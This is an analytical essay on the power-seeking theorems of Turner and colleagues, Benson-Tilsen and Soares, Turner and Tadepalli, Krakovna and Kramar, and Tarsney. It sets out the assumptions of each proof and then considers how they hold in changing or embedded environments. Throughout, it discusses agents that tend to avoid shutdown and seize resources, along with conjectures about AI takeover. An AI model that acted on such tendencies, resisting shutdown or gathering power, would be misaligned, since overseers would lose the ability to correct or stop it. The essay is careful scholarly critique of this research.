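# Power-seeking theorems and environments that change, grow and contain the agent

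## What the power-seeking theorems prove and what they assume

Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means, such as staying in operation and gathering resources, are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so agents with quite different goals have reason to pursue them. Stephen Omohundro argued for the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an influential version in 2012. If it holds for advanced artificial intelligence, a system built to prove theorems and one built to run a warehouse might both have reason to resist shutdown. Critics, including Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker, have replied that people who worry about this are attributing human drives to machines.

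Some researchers have tried to settle part of this dispute by proof. A power-seeking theorem shows that, under stated conditions, most goals favour actions that keep more options or resources. The central results are in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), and most later theorems build on its model, as Thorstad points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). These proofs assume a world with a finite list of states and rules that never change, and they place the agent outside it. The real world changes, produces situations that nobody listed, and contains the agent along with its hardware and its overseers. To judge whether the proofs tell us anything about the real world, we need to know exactly what they establish and where each assumption enters.

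### A world of eight states

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, and a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with an environment of eight states. From Start, the agent can go left, go right, or go directly to Shutdown. The left room has an entrance, L0, and two inner states, L1 and L2. At L1 the agent can stay put or move to L2, but from L2 it must return to L1. The right room has an entrance, R0, and two inner states, R1 and R2, and the agent can stay in either inner state or move between them. Shutdown leads only to itself, which makes it a terminal state. This environment is deterministic, but the theorems also cover stochastic ones.

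A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. A reward function R represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count by giving a reward t steps ahead the weight γ^t. At γ = 1/2, a reward three steps ahead has weight 1/8. As γ approaches 1, that weight approaches 1.

A policy's visit distribution records how much discounted time the policy spends in each state. An agent that stays at L1 forever accumulates 1/(1−γ) there and nothing elsewhere. An agent that alternates between L1 and L2 accumulates 1/(1−γ²) at L1 and γ/(1−γ²) at L2. The entries add up to 1/(1−γ) for every policy. The value of a policy is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state.

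The environment alone determines which visit distributions an agent can bring about from a given state s, and the reward function only weights them. The set of these distributions, written F(s), is therefore a precise version of "the agent's options at s". The agent has one option at shutdown, two at L1 and three at R1. One of the three at R1 is to alternate between R1 and R2, which never earns more reward than settling in the better of the two. The proofs can ignore such "dominated" options.

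### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging. Choose a distribution 𝒟 over reward functions, work out the best attainable value V* from state s under each, and take the mean. Two corrections follow. They subtract the reward of the present state, because the agent is already there and cannot do anything about it, and they rescale, because total value usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1:

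POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[ V*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

Suppose every state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At shutdown, the agent collects the same reward at every step, so the expression reduces to that reward, and the POWER of shutdown is its mean, 1/2. At R1, the agent settles in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The larger of two such draws has mean 2/3, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3.

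L1 takes a little more work. If L1 pays more than L2, the agent stays. If L2 pays more, the agent does best by alternating, since it can be at L2 only every other step. One expression covers both cases: the larger of the two rewards, plus γ times the reward of L1, all divided by 1+γ. Taking the mean gives

POWER(L1, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2) / (1+γ)

which is about 0.61 at γ = 1/2 and falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1. The left room sits between shutdown and the right room for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

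One action counts as seeking more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the state it leads to is at least as great. If an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, their POWER differs by at most (1−γ) times the range of possible rewards. This bound is small for a far-sighted agent (γ near 1), so large differences in POWER come from steps the agent cannot undo.

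### The exact sense of "most"

These numbers depend on drawing rewards uniformly. If all the reward is on shutdown, then shutdown has the highest POWER in the environment. Any claim about what "most" goals favour therefore needs a way of counting goals that does not depend on the choice of prior.

The paper uses the orbit of a reward function, which is the set of all reward functions obtained by rearranging which states get which rewards. If the eight states carry eight different rewards, the orbit has 8! = 40,320 members. If one state carries a reward of 1 and the other seven carry 0, the orbit has eight. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which contains the distributions produced by the same rearrangements.

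The statement f₁ ≥most f₂ compares two quantities that depend on the reward distribution, such as the POWER of two states. It means that, in the orbit of every distribution 𝒟 under consideration, at least as many members have f₁ > f₂ as have f₁ < f₂. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which one side cannot lose.

The technical meaning of "most" is weaker than the everyday one because it allows ties. For example, in the orbit with a single rewarded state, at γ = 1/2, going right from Start is optimal if the reward is anywhere in the right room, and going left is optimal if it is anywhere in the left room. If the reward is on Start or shutdown, the two actions are equally good. The count is three to three, and the definition still says that "most" reward functions favour right. The right room's extra freedom makes a difference only in other orbits.

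The count also gives every rearrangement the same weight, although some members of an orbit may be more likely than others to be the goal that somebody specifies, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. The results hold only for pairs of options. Most distributions rank shutdown below L1, and most rank L1 below R1, but most need not rank all three in that order, because the two majorities may not contain the same distributions.

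### The theorems and the swap behind them

F_a is the set of options open to an agent that takes action a at state s. F_a "contains a copy" of F_b if some pairwise swap of states, φ, turns every member of F_b into a member of F_a. P(s, a, γ) is the probability, under 𝒟, that a is optimal at s.

Proposition 6.9 states that keeping options open tends to increase POWER and tends to be optimal. If F_a contains a copy of F_b, then for every γ from 0 to 1:

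- E[POWER after a] ≥most E[POWER after b], provided b cannot lead back to s;
- P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, b, γ), provided the agent can get from s to the states beyond a and b only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, at s.

If *a* also gives access to a non-dominated option outside the copy, the reverse statements fail for 0 < γ < 1, so *a* is strictly favored in some orbits.

The reasoning is short enough to give for the two rooms. Let φ exchange L0 with R0, L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, and leave Start and shutdown alone. Suppose that under some reward function going left is worth more than going right. Now swap the rewards between the rooms. The right room holds the rewards that the left room used to hold, and it allows every route that the left room allowed, so going right is worth at least what going left was worth before. The left room holds the old right-hand rewards but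 allows only some of the right-hand routes, so going left is worth at most what going right was worth before. In one line:

right after the swap ≥ left before > right before ≥ left after the swap

Every reward function that favours left thus has a partner that favours right. Applying the swap twice restores the original function, so no two left-favouring functions share a partner. There are therefore at least as many right-favouring functions as left-favouring ones, which is all that ≥most requires.

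Turner and colleagues admit that environments seldom meet the conditions of Proposition 6.9, which require one region to reproduce another step for step. Theorem 6.13 has weaker conditions. It covers agents that maximise average reward over an infinite future (the case γ = 1), for which only the pattern of states they settle into matters. A recurrent state distribution gives the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. Staying at R1 produces one such distribution, and alternating between L1 and L2 produces another, with half the time spent in each.

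Let X and Y be sets of such patterns available from s. Suppose that X contains a copy of Y, and that the patterns in X and Y share no states with the non-dominated patterns outside them. Then

P(X, average) ≥most P(Y, average)

where P(X, average) is the probability that some pattern in X yields the highest average reward. In words, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. One can check this by hand. Give a reward of 1 to two of the eight states and 0 to the other six, which can happen in 28 ways. Ending up in the right room is average-optimal, and ending up in the left is not, in 11 of them. The reverse holds in 8. In the remaining 9 the two rooms are level. Eleven to eight is a majority, though hardly a landslide.

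Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state x in which an agent can stay forever. If the agent can also reach some other state of that sort, then

P(all patterns except staying at x, average) ≥most P(staying at x, average)

and with a third such state the reverse fails. Let x be shutdown, and the result is that average-optimal policies tend to avoid it. With uniform rewards in the eight-state world, shutdown gives the best long-run average with a probability of about 0.24. In Pac-Man, the authors' larger illustration, death leads to a single "game over" state while survival keeps thousands of patterns open.

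The corollary applies to a robot idling at one spot in the middle of a room just as it applies to shutdown. Average-optimal robots tend not to stay on that exact spot, though they may well cross it. Shutdown differs only in that an agent cannot leave it once it has entered.

An action that leads to a state with higher POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. An appendix gives an environment in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, yet north is optimal with probability 1/3 and north-east with probability 2/3. The claim that optimal policies seek power is therefore false in some environments, so it is not true by definition. The theorems give conditions under which it tends to be true.

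### The assumptions, one by one

1. The set of states is finite and fixed before the agent acts. An orbit consists of rearrangements over that set, and "most" compares two counts of them. If a ninth state turned up halfway through, the reward function would have no entry for it.

2. The rules never change. T carries no time index. The right room has to go on containing a copy of the left one at every step, and a recurrent state distribution is a limit over infinitely many steps under the same T.

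3. The agent observes everything. A policy takes the state itself as its input, so the agent always knows where it is.

4. The policy is optimal for its reward function. An appendix shows how much this matters. One branch of its example leads to two end states that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but two of these lie behind single actions hidden among 10^(10^10). POWER ranks the second branch at least as high for most reward distributions, although an agent that learns by trial and error would do better on the first. The appendix defines a version of POWER for such limited agents, but the main theorems keep to optimal ones.

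5. Rewards attach to states. A goal is one number per state. A goal about how the agent behaves, or about how a situation came about, fits only if the states already record those facts. The swap also treats every reassignment of rewards as an equally good goal, however odd.

6. There is one agent. Anyone else is part of T. The ghosts in Pac-Man, for example, follow the same rule whatever policy the player adopts, and they never learn.

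7. The agent is outside the environment. Neither its policy nor its reward function appears among the states, so nothing that happens can alter them. This holds even at shutdown, where the model goes on crediting the agent with the reward of that state at every step; that is where the POWER of 1/2 comes from. (Whether a single inescapable state is the right way to draw shutdown is a matter of dispute.)

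The theorems also require the symmetry itself, in addition to the seven assumptions. Turner and colleagues expect it to be common at γ = 1 because many reinforcement learning environments are spatially regular. For example, a robot that can move freely among three similar rooms has three similar sets of resting patterns. They also note that irregular randomness in the dynamics can break the symmetry, and they leave "almost similar" sets to later work.

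### What the authors conjecture and do not prove

Turner and colleagues state that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite MDPs, that many real tasks are partially observable, and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures that far-sighted optimal agents, those with γ close to 1, will tend to gain power by gathering resources, and that anyone else who shares the environment will be worse off for it. No theorem in the paper directly supports this. The formalism contains no resources and no second agent to harm, and the paper acknowledges that it is not yet formally understood when POWER-seeking disempowers others. The results also don't fully cover γ close to 1. POWER varies continuously with γ, so strict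 POWER comparisons at γ = 1 carry over to nearby values, but the paper leaves that step to future work for the average-optimality results.

Most of the concern comes from the conjecture. Keeping options open is often harmless, and sometimes it is what a designer would want. For example, the paper says Proposition 6.9 also suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase, since smashing it would close off options. Concluding that agents will compete over resources requires premises about what the options are and who else depends on them.

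Some predictions made alongside the theorems are much bolder than the theorems. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He put the chance that unaligned AI wipes out humanity within fifty years at about 70 per cent, and said he would not lay out the full case for that figure there. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more careful and treats power-seeking as established in the settings where proof and measurement are now possible. It also repeats Turner's own caution that trained policies do not optimise reward.

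Thorstad argues that even a general proof about what is useful would not be enough to establish the argument for catastrophe. That argument requires that agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded, and an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. This seems right for the results above, which rank actions by how often they are optimal and do not measure harm to others. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) keeps the idea that power is a convergent goal but criticizes the theorems for their substantial assumptions about the situations an agent faces.

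### Three ways for an environment to differ

Three properties of real environments directly conflict with the assumptions above. They are easy to confuse with one another because the world as a whole has all three.

An environment is non-stationary if its transition function depends on time, so that the same action in the same state can have different probabilities of leading to a given next state at different times. In symbols, T_t(s, a) ≠ T_u(s, a) for some state s, action a, and times t and u. The eight-state world becomes non-stationary if the passage between R1 and R2 closes for good at step 100. It still has eight states, and nothing that happens in them can change the agent's policy.

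An environment is open-ended if it keeps producing states and actions that are not on a finite list drawn up beforehand, however long the list is. A counter that climbs forever meets this definition trivially, because a simple rule generates every number in advance. The cases where nobody has such a rule are harder. A building game in which a player can join any two objects to make a new one, and then join that one to others, is open-ended but has neither of the other properties. The number of possible objects is unlimited, but the rule for joining them stays the same, and the program that plays the game runs on a computer that nothing in the game can affect.

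An agent is embedded if whatever selects its actions is itself part of the environment's state. The state then consists of m, the agent's own memory and hardware, and w, everything else. The agent follows the policy π_m, and the transition function can change m. For example, a robot might move on a floor of nine squares, with one bit of memory that determines whether it heads for the charger or the door. One square has a magnet that flips the bit. This world has eighteen states (nine positions times two values of the bit), and its rules are constant, so it is neither open-ended nor non-stationary. But if a designer chose the robot's policy at the outset and assumed that it would stay in force, that assumption would fail the first time the robot crossed the magnet.

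## Other proofs and the assumptions each one drops

At least four other papers prove results close to those of Turner and colleagues, and each drops some of the seven assumptions or rearranges them. The oldest was published five years before theirs and does not count goals.

### Resources that pay for themselves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned Omohundro's claim about gathering resources into a model. Their universe consists of n regions. Region i has a state sᵢ, and a transition function Tᵢ gives its next state from its present state and the agent's action there. The agent also holds a pool of resources. At each step it divides some or all of the pool among the regions, and the share it puts into a region determines which actions it can take there. Each action then returns some resources, perhaps none and perhaps more than went in.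 All these sets are finite. The agent plans a whole sequence of actions that ends in a halt, and it cares only about the final state of the universe:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each region, so it can be indifferent to one part of the world. It is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ is the same for every state of that region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked whether the agent would leave such a region alone.

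In the paper, an action is null if it yields no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for one region in which every step returns at least the resources it used and at least one step yields something new. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start. The paper's example of a cheap lunch is solar panels, which take energy to build and later generate enough to replace it. But the formal definition requires every step to return what it used, so the panels qualify only if a single time step includes both building them and recovering the energy.

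Lemma 1 concerns a feasible strategy b that takes only null actions in region i, and a cheap lunch there that needs only resources b leaves idle or assigns to that region. The agent can follow the lunch in region i and b everywhere else. If it is indifferent to region i, it gets the same utility as under b. The proof goes step by step through time. The lunch returns all the resources it takes, so the pool never falls below its level under b, and the agent still has enough resources for every action that b takes elsewhere. The other regions therefore pass through the same states as under b, and region i contributes the same constant to the agent's utility.

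Theorem 1 concludes only that if b is optimal, some optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region i; another may not. Let u be the value of the best result the agent can get outside region i without that region's resources. Theorem 2 shows that if the lunch makes possible a strategy worth more than u, every optimal strategy takes a non-null action in region i. Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the difference in value, to the agent, between the region's best and worst states.

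The Bit Universe is a toy example of how extreme this can be. Each region is a row of m cells holding 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the cell into X, or spend one unit to flip a cell between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose the agent gives weight to every region except h, and those other regions contain at least m zeros. Then every optimal strategy burns all of region h, or all but one cell. If the agent gives region h some weight, it still leaves at most one 0 there. In both cases, anyone who lives in region h and prefers some other pattern does not get it.

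Benson-Tilsen and Soares's argument depends on the premise that resources are "never detrimental", because they can only add to the agent's freedom of action. This is true by construction in their model, because idle resources carry over intact, neither the transition functions nor the utility function depends on how much the agent holds, and regions affect one another only through the resource pool. Outside the model, a stock of fuel can catch fire, and a mine in one valley can poison the river in the next. Either would break Lemma 1, whose proof requires the other regions to pass through the same states as before.

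Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude from Theorem 3 that most agents will have a strong incentive to seize useful resources. But the theorem applies to any single agent that meets its conditions, and doesn't establish how many agents or goals that covers. Their claim that a powerful AI would strip the Earth also goes beyond the theorem. They cite about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per square metre of land per day, and about 10⁸ joules per square metre stored in biomass. These figures show that the energy exists, but whether taking it would be a "cheap lunch" depends on the resources required, including those needed to overcome anyone who objects.

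Benson-Tilsen and Soares list several limits of their work. Their agent maximises perfectly, which requires something close to omniscience, so the results may have little bearing on what a limited algorithm would find. The model can handle other agents only if the agent already has some way of predicting how its actions will affect the regions those agents occupy. It also gives the agent "special status in the laws of physics", which makes self-preservation awkward to express. A modeller could represent death by stipulating that the agent has no effective actions left once certain regions enter certain states, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such devices ad hoc. They would prefer to model the agent as part of its environment, though they say it is not entirely clear how.

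### Procedures that a new goal can redirect

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give up optimality. They consider any decision procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a utility function, and they write p(B | θ) for the probability that it picks something from the set B. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable from A to B if, whenever it favours A, a change of parameter makes it favour B. The exact definition calls for n permutations φ₁, …, φₙ. For every θ with p(A | θ) > p(B | θ):

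- each permutation reverses the preference, so p(A | φᵢθ) < p(B | φᵢθ);
- each permuted parameter is still among the parameters under consideration;
- two different permutations never lead to the same parameter, even from different starting points.

Theorem 3.6 states that in every orbit of such a procedure, at least n times as many parameters favour B as favour A. The proof matches each parameter that favours A with n partners that favour B, and no two parameters share a partner.

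In the paper's Pac-Man example, going left means death and going right leads to a cherry or an apple. Let A contain death and B contain the two fruits, and assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes in all six possible orders. An agent that maximises utility chooses fruit in four cases and death in two, and so does an agent that minimises utility. A Boltzmann-rational agent, which picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, also chooses fruit with high probability in four cases.

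These procedures have one thing in common: they depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. Theorem A.13 covers every procedure of this kind. Suppose B contains n copies of A, and let φ swap A with one of the copies, B′, while leaving the full set of options unchanged. If outcomes and utilities change places together, the procedure works with the same numbers as before, so the chance of choosing A before the swap equals the chance of choosing B′ after it. Starting from a utility function that favours A, we get

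B after ≥ B′ after = A before > B before ≥ B′ before = A after

This repeats the two-rooms argument with probabilities of choice in place of values. It covers agents that draw k options at random and take the best, and quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of options (here, all options start out equally likely). It also covers satisficers, which pick at random among the options that are good enough.

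The satisficer shows how little the theorem can guarantee. If it accepts anything worth at least 3, it always picks fruit when death has utility 0. When death has utility 5 or 10, death and one fruit are both acceptable, and it picks each half the time. It therefore strictly favours fruit in two cases out of six and is evenly split in the other four. A caption in the paper puts the strict share at two thirds for all the procedures it illustrates, but by the paper's own numbers the satisficer's share is one third. The theorem guarantees only that B is *at least as likely* as A in at least n/(n+1) of each orbit, which includes ties. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of walking into the ghost therefore counts towards the tendency to survive.

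The formal definition of retargetability is broader than the word suggests, because it also covers a procedure that ignores θ and picks one of the three outcomes at random. This procedure never favours death over the two fruits together, so it has no such preference to reverse.

What Theorem 3.6 predicts depends on what the permutations rearrange. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. If the procedure responds to rewards on actions, most rewards lead it to choose one of those four and die. If it responds to rewards on later outcomes, most rewards lead it to climb down and live. The theorem applies in both cases, so to predict survival we must first know that training can redirect the system from one long-term outcome to another.

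Turner and Tadepalli expect algorithms to become easier to redirect as they improve. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never leaves the first room of the game, so no reward can teach it to go elsewhere. Go-Explore, which explores much better, probably can be redirected. They call the extension to real-world agents speculation, which seems right. Better exploration makes an algorithm easier to redirect, but the theorem still requires a suitable set of permutations, and nobody has shown one for a large trained system.

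### Goals that fit the training data

Designers train an agent until it behaves well, which rules out many goals, rather than picking a goal at random from an orbit. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether the tendency to seek power persists after this selection.

The agent trains in a finite MDP and visits only some of its states. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in the visited states are optimal. For example, in the game CoinRun the coin sits at the end of every training level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training data. When experimenters moved the coin, the CoinRun agent ran past it to the end.

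Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state from which it can reach no training state. One action is certain to lead to shutdown, and the others lead elsewhere. No reward is negative. Some reachable states are recurrent, meaning that some policy is certain to return to them again and again. For each recurrent state, V is the expected number of visits, with later visits discounted, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. For example, if the agent reaches a state after 30 steps and then never leaves, V is about 0.47 at γ = 0.9 and about 75 at γ = 0.99.

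The proof needs V > 1. If shutdown is optimal under the learned goal, its reward must be at least V times the recurrent state's reward, and therefore larger, because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once. If the two rewards are swapped, the larger one counts V times and the smaller one once, so shutdown is no longer optimal. Each recurrent state with V > 1 gives a different swap. With n such states, the authors conclude from Theorem 3.6 that at least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or at least 90 per cent when n is nine.

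The result depends on shutdown giving reward only once. If shutdown gave reward at every step, as in the 2021 model, the swap could fail for a recurrent state that the agent can visit only every other step, and n would shrink.

The proof also seems to need a condition that Krakovna and Kramar do not list. They assume that a goal stays compatible with training when the rewards on unvisited states are rearranged. But if an untried action in a training state led to one of those unvisited states, a large new reward there could make the agent's training behaviour suboptimal, and the rearranged goal would no longer be compatible with training. CoinRun avoids this problem because no training level leads into a test level, but an agent that trains and works in the same world may face it.

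*The Veto Variable* says the result still relies on an idealisation, but one about training-compatibility instead of optimality. This slightly overstates the change, because the proof still assumes that the agent acts optimally for whatever goal it has learned.

Krakovna and Kramar turn the share of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that this assumption is implausible. Someone who sees an unattended albino snake for the first time knows not to steal it, because they can apply what they have learned about theft. Under the uniform draw, however, a goal that favours walking away is no more likely than an otherwise identical goal that favours taking the snake. Thorstad argues that current models learn features such as theft and apply them to new cases, so an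 agent could also learn that it should honour shutdown requests.

This objection to the uniform draw seems correct, and Krakovna and Kramar list the draw among the simplifications they would like relaxed. But the objection is less reassuring about shutdown, because the CoinRun agent also carried a feature over to new levels, and it was the wrong one. If learned goals generalise through features, the probability that an agent will resist shutdown is not n/(n+1), and could be lower or higher.

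### Three strengths of convergence

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* drops discounting and rewards on states. Its agent moves through a finite decision tree of choices, chance events and final outcomes. The set of possible outcomes is finite and has at least three members. Each strategy for the tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome, and L(t) is the set of lotteries available in tree t. The agent maximises the expected value of a utility function over outcomes.

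Tarsney represents our ignorance of the agent's goals by drawing the utility function at random. The distribution must be indifferent to the labels of the outcomes, must not rule out any region of possible utility functions, and must give probability zero to caring about nothing. Beyond that it can be anything. A ranking of trees is then

- *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two trees;
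- *strictly* convergent if it is more likely to;
- *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1.

The condition must hold for every admissible distribution.

Suppose tree t₁ offers every lottery that t₂ offers and at least one more. Ranking t₁ above t₂ is strictly convergent, because some utility functions make the extra lottery best and none makes t₂ better than t₁. If the lotteries of t₂ all lie in the interior of L(t₁), the ranking is absolutely convergent, because t₁ lets the agent improve on any choice in t₂ by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Survival can be treated as t₁ and destruction as t₂ if a surviving agent could do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed, which Tarsney admits is an idealisation.

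In practice, one set of options rarely contains another outright, because most choices rule something out. Tarsney therefore also allows the outcomes to be relabelled before the sets are compared. The interior version remains strictly convergent, but plain inclusion becomes only weakly convergent. For example, suppose one branch gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), and the other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The second branch contains a relabelled copy of the first and an extra option, but the agent still takes the first branch whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, which is exactly as likely as the reverse.

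Tarsney proves that no definition of power, however good, can rank every pair of trees. Suppose there are four outcomes. The "shield" tree lets the agent eliminate one outcome and gives each of the others a probability of 1/3. The "boost" tree lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is content with any outcome but one expects a utility of 1 from the shield and 5/6 from the boost. An agent that wants only one outcome expects 1/3 from the shield and 1/2 from the boost. Admissible distributions can come arbitrarily close to containing only the first kind of agent, or only the second. So whichever tree a ranking puts first, a random agent is likely to choose the other under some admissible distribution.

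POWER assigns a number to every state once we fix a distribution over rewards, but Tarsney's result implies that no single score can predict choices across all the distributions he allows.

The exception is an agent within reach of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. L(t) then contains every possible lottery, so no utility function prefers another tree. Expected utility also varies continuously with the set of available lotteries, so *nearly* absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of such power than about agents in a world where nobody can get close to it and trying is dangerous. The prediction therefore depends on how powerful the agent can become, which the theorems do not specify. The exception also assumes a fixed list of outcomes, since the agent's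 power would no longer be absolute if a new outcome appeared that it could not bring about.

### Fixed lists and agents outside the world

All four papers work from a finite list that somebody draws up in advance. Turner and Tadepalli come closest to avoiding this. Their Theorem 3.6 does not assume a finite environment, and the parameter entries it permutes need not be outcomes. In one version of Montezuma's Revenge, the entries are four coefficients that reward keys, swords, torches and amulets, while the number of possible screens is enormous. But a fifth kind of item would have no coefficient. Turner and Tadepalli also say they do not see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

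None of the papers proves a result about an agent that its environment can alter. Tarsney's agents are certain that their utilities will not change. Krakovna and Kramar's agent acquires its goal in training and keeps it afterwards. Turner and Tadepalli's Theorem 3.6 is about functions and mentions neither an agent nor an environment, so we could read p(B | θ) as the probability that a machine built with goal θ ends up in B after the world has rewritten its memory several times. The theorem would apply if that whole process were retargetable, but Turner and Tadepalli do not prove that it is, and in their examples the policy stays fixed once training ends.

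In the table, "kept" means the proof makes the assumption, and "not needed" means the proof works without it. The column for Turner and Tadepalli describes only Theorem 3.6. Applications of that theorem often make some of the assumptions marked "not needed".

| Assumption | Turner and colleagues | Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Turner and Tadepalli | Krakovna and Kramar | Tarsney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
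| Finite list fixed in advance | Kept (states) | Kept (states, actions, resources) | Kept (entries to permute) | Kept (states, actions) | Kept (outcomes) |
| Rules never change | Kept | Kept | Not needed | Kept | Not needed, if the tree includes the changes |
| Agent observes everything | Kept | Kept | Not needed | Kept | Relaxed: missing information enters as chance |
| Optimal choice | Kept | Kept | Not needed | Kept, for the learned goal | Kept |
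| Rewards attach to states | Kept | Final state only | Not needed | Kept, none negative | Replaced by utility over final outcomes |
| One agent | Kept | Kept; others are part of a region | Not modelled | Kept | Kept; others enter as chance |
| Agent outside the environment | Kept | Kept | Not modelled | Kept | Kept |
| Condition in place of the 2021 symmetry | – | A useful cheap lunch | Retargetability | Recurrent states beyond training | Goals drawn without regard to labels |

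## Environments whose rules change over time

Rules that a model treats as fixed can change for several reasons. Some changes follow a known schedule, such as a tide or the expiry of a licence. The agent causes others itself, as when a heavy robot wears out a floor that it will later need to cross. Still others come from sources that neither the agent nor its designers can foresee. (Other agents who respond to this one can change the rules too, but they bring separate difficulties.)

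The standard fix is to add whatever drives the change to the state. This works even for random changes, provided someone can list them and give their probabilities. For example, if the passage between R1 and R2 has a 1 per cent chance of closing for good at each step, splitting each of the eight states into an "open" and a "closed" version produces an ordinary MDP with sixteen states and constant rules. The agent must be able to see whether the passage is open, since the theorems assume full observation. If nobody can list the possible changes, they cannot be added to the state, and the theorems do not apply.

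### Adding a clock

For scheduled change, the missing variable is the time. Replace each state s with a set of pairs (s, t), and let

T′((s′, t+1) | (s, t), a) = T_t(s′ | s, a)

The new rules T′ need no time index, because the state now includes the time. But an agent in this enlarged world can never return to a state it has left, so it never settles into the long-run patterns that Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14 concern. A clock that runs forever also produces infinitely many states, while the theorems require a finite number.

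A modeller can keep the list of state-time pairs finite by ending the time count at some step N, but must then decide what happens there. If every run ends in one shared final state, all policies have the same long-run average reward, and Theorem 6.13 cannot distinguish between them. If each pair (s, N) leads back to itself, Corollary 6.14 applies again, but its result depends only on the rewards at step N. That result is informative if the rules have settled by then, but tells us little if N is just where the modeller chose to stop.

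Rules that repeat are easier to handle. If the state includes a clock that alternates between day and night, shutdown becomes a loop of two states. Corollary 6.14 no longer applies, because the agent cannot stay in any single state. Theorem 6.13 still applies, because the long-run patterns other than shutdown include staying at R1 day and night, which is a copy of being shut down day and night.

Proposition 6.9 compares whole paths, so it does not need any state to recur. Over a finite horizon, its conditions work out as follows:

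- Action b must not lead back to s. The clock guarantees this.
- The options after a must contain a copy of the options after b. Reaching (s, t) takes a fixed number of steps, so the copy has to match step by step: whatever b allows at step 40, a must allow at step 40. A change that affects both branches alike does no harm, but one that restricts only a can break the copy.
- For the claim about optimality, the agent must have no other route to the states beyond a and b. This holds at Start if each final state leads only to itself, because the one other action leads to shutdown. But suppose the agent could also wait at Start for a step. It could then be at (R1, 5) either by going right at once or by waiting first, and the condition would fail.

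Adding a clock to the state also changes which goals the theorem counts. If the eight-state world runs from step 0 to step 200, it now has 1,608 states, and a reward function can give each of them a different reward. A goal that assigns eight different rewards to the original states and ignores the time has an orbit of more than 10^1,400 members in this enlarged world, but only 40,320 of them ignore the time. A majority in the full orbit could therefore hold because of goals that nobody would think of giving an agent, such as "be at R1 on step 17 and at L2 on step 90", and still fail among goals that ignore the time.

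If the passage between R1 and R2 closes at step 100, most goals that ignore the time still favor the right room, because the agent can move to the better of R1 and R2 before then and stay there. But a goal that refers to the time may reward alternating. The agent can alternate until step 200 in the left room, whereas in the right room it has to stop at step 100. Neither room then contains a copy of the other, so Proposition 6.9 no longer gives a ranking of the two.

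This problem disappears when the same swap of states works at every step. The swap turns time-independent goals into other time-independent goals, so the majority holds among those goals as well as in the full orbit.

### Recording every action

When the agent causes the change, adding a clock to the state is not enough. In the worn floor example, the state needs a count of crossings. If any past action might affect the rules, the state has to include a log of every past action. This leads to an objection that a critic put to Turner in an online debate.

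Suppose k actions are available in every state. When the state includes the log, each action leads to a different state, so the environment becomes a regular tree with k branches at every state. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, all states have the same POWER (or all states at the same depth, if the log has a maximum length). This includes shutdown states, because the log still records the agent's choice of action after the machine stops, and a reward function can give each entry a different value. Proposition 6.9 remains true, but each branch now contains a copy of every other, so no action has a majority in any orbit.

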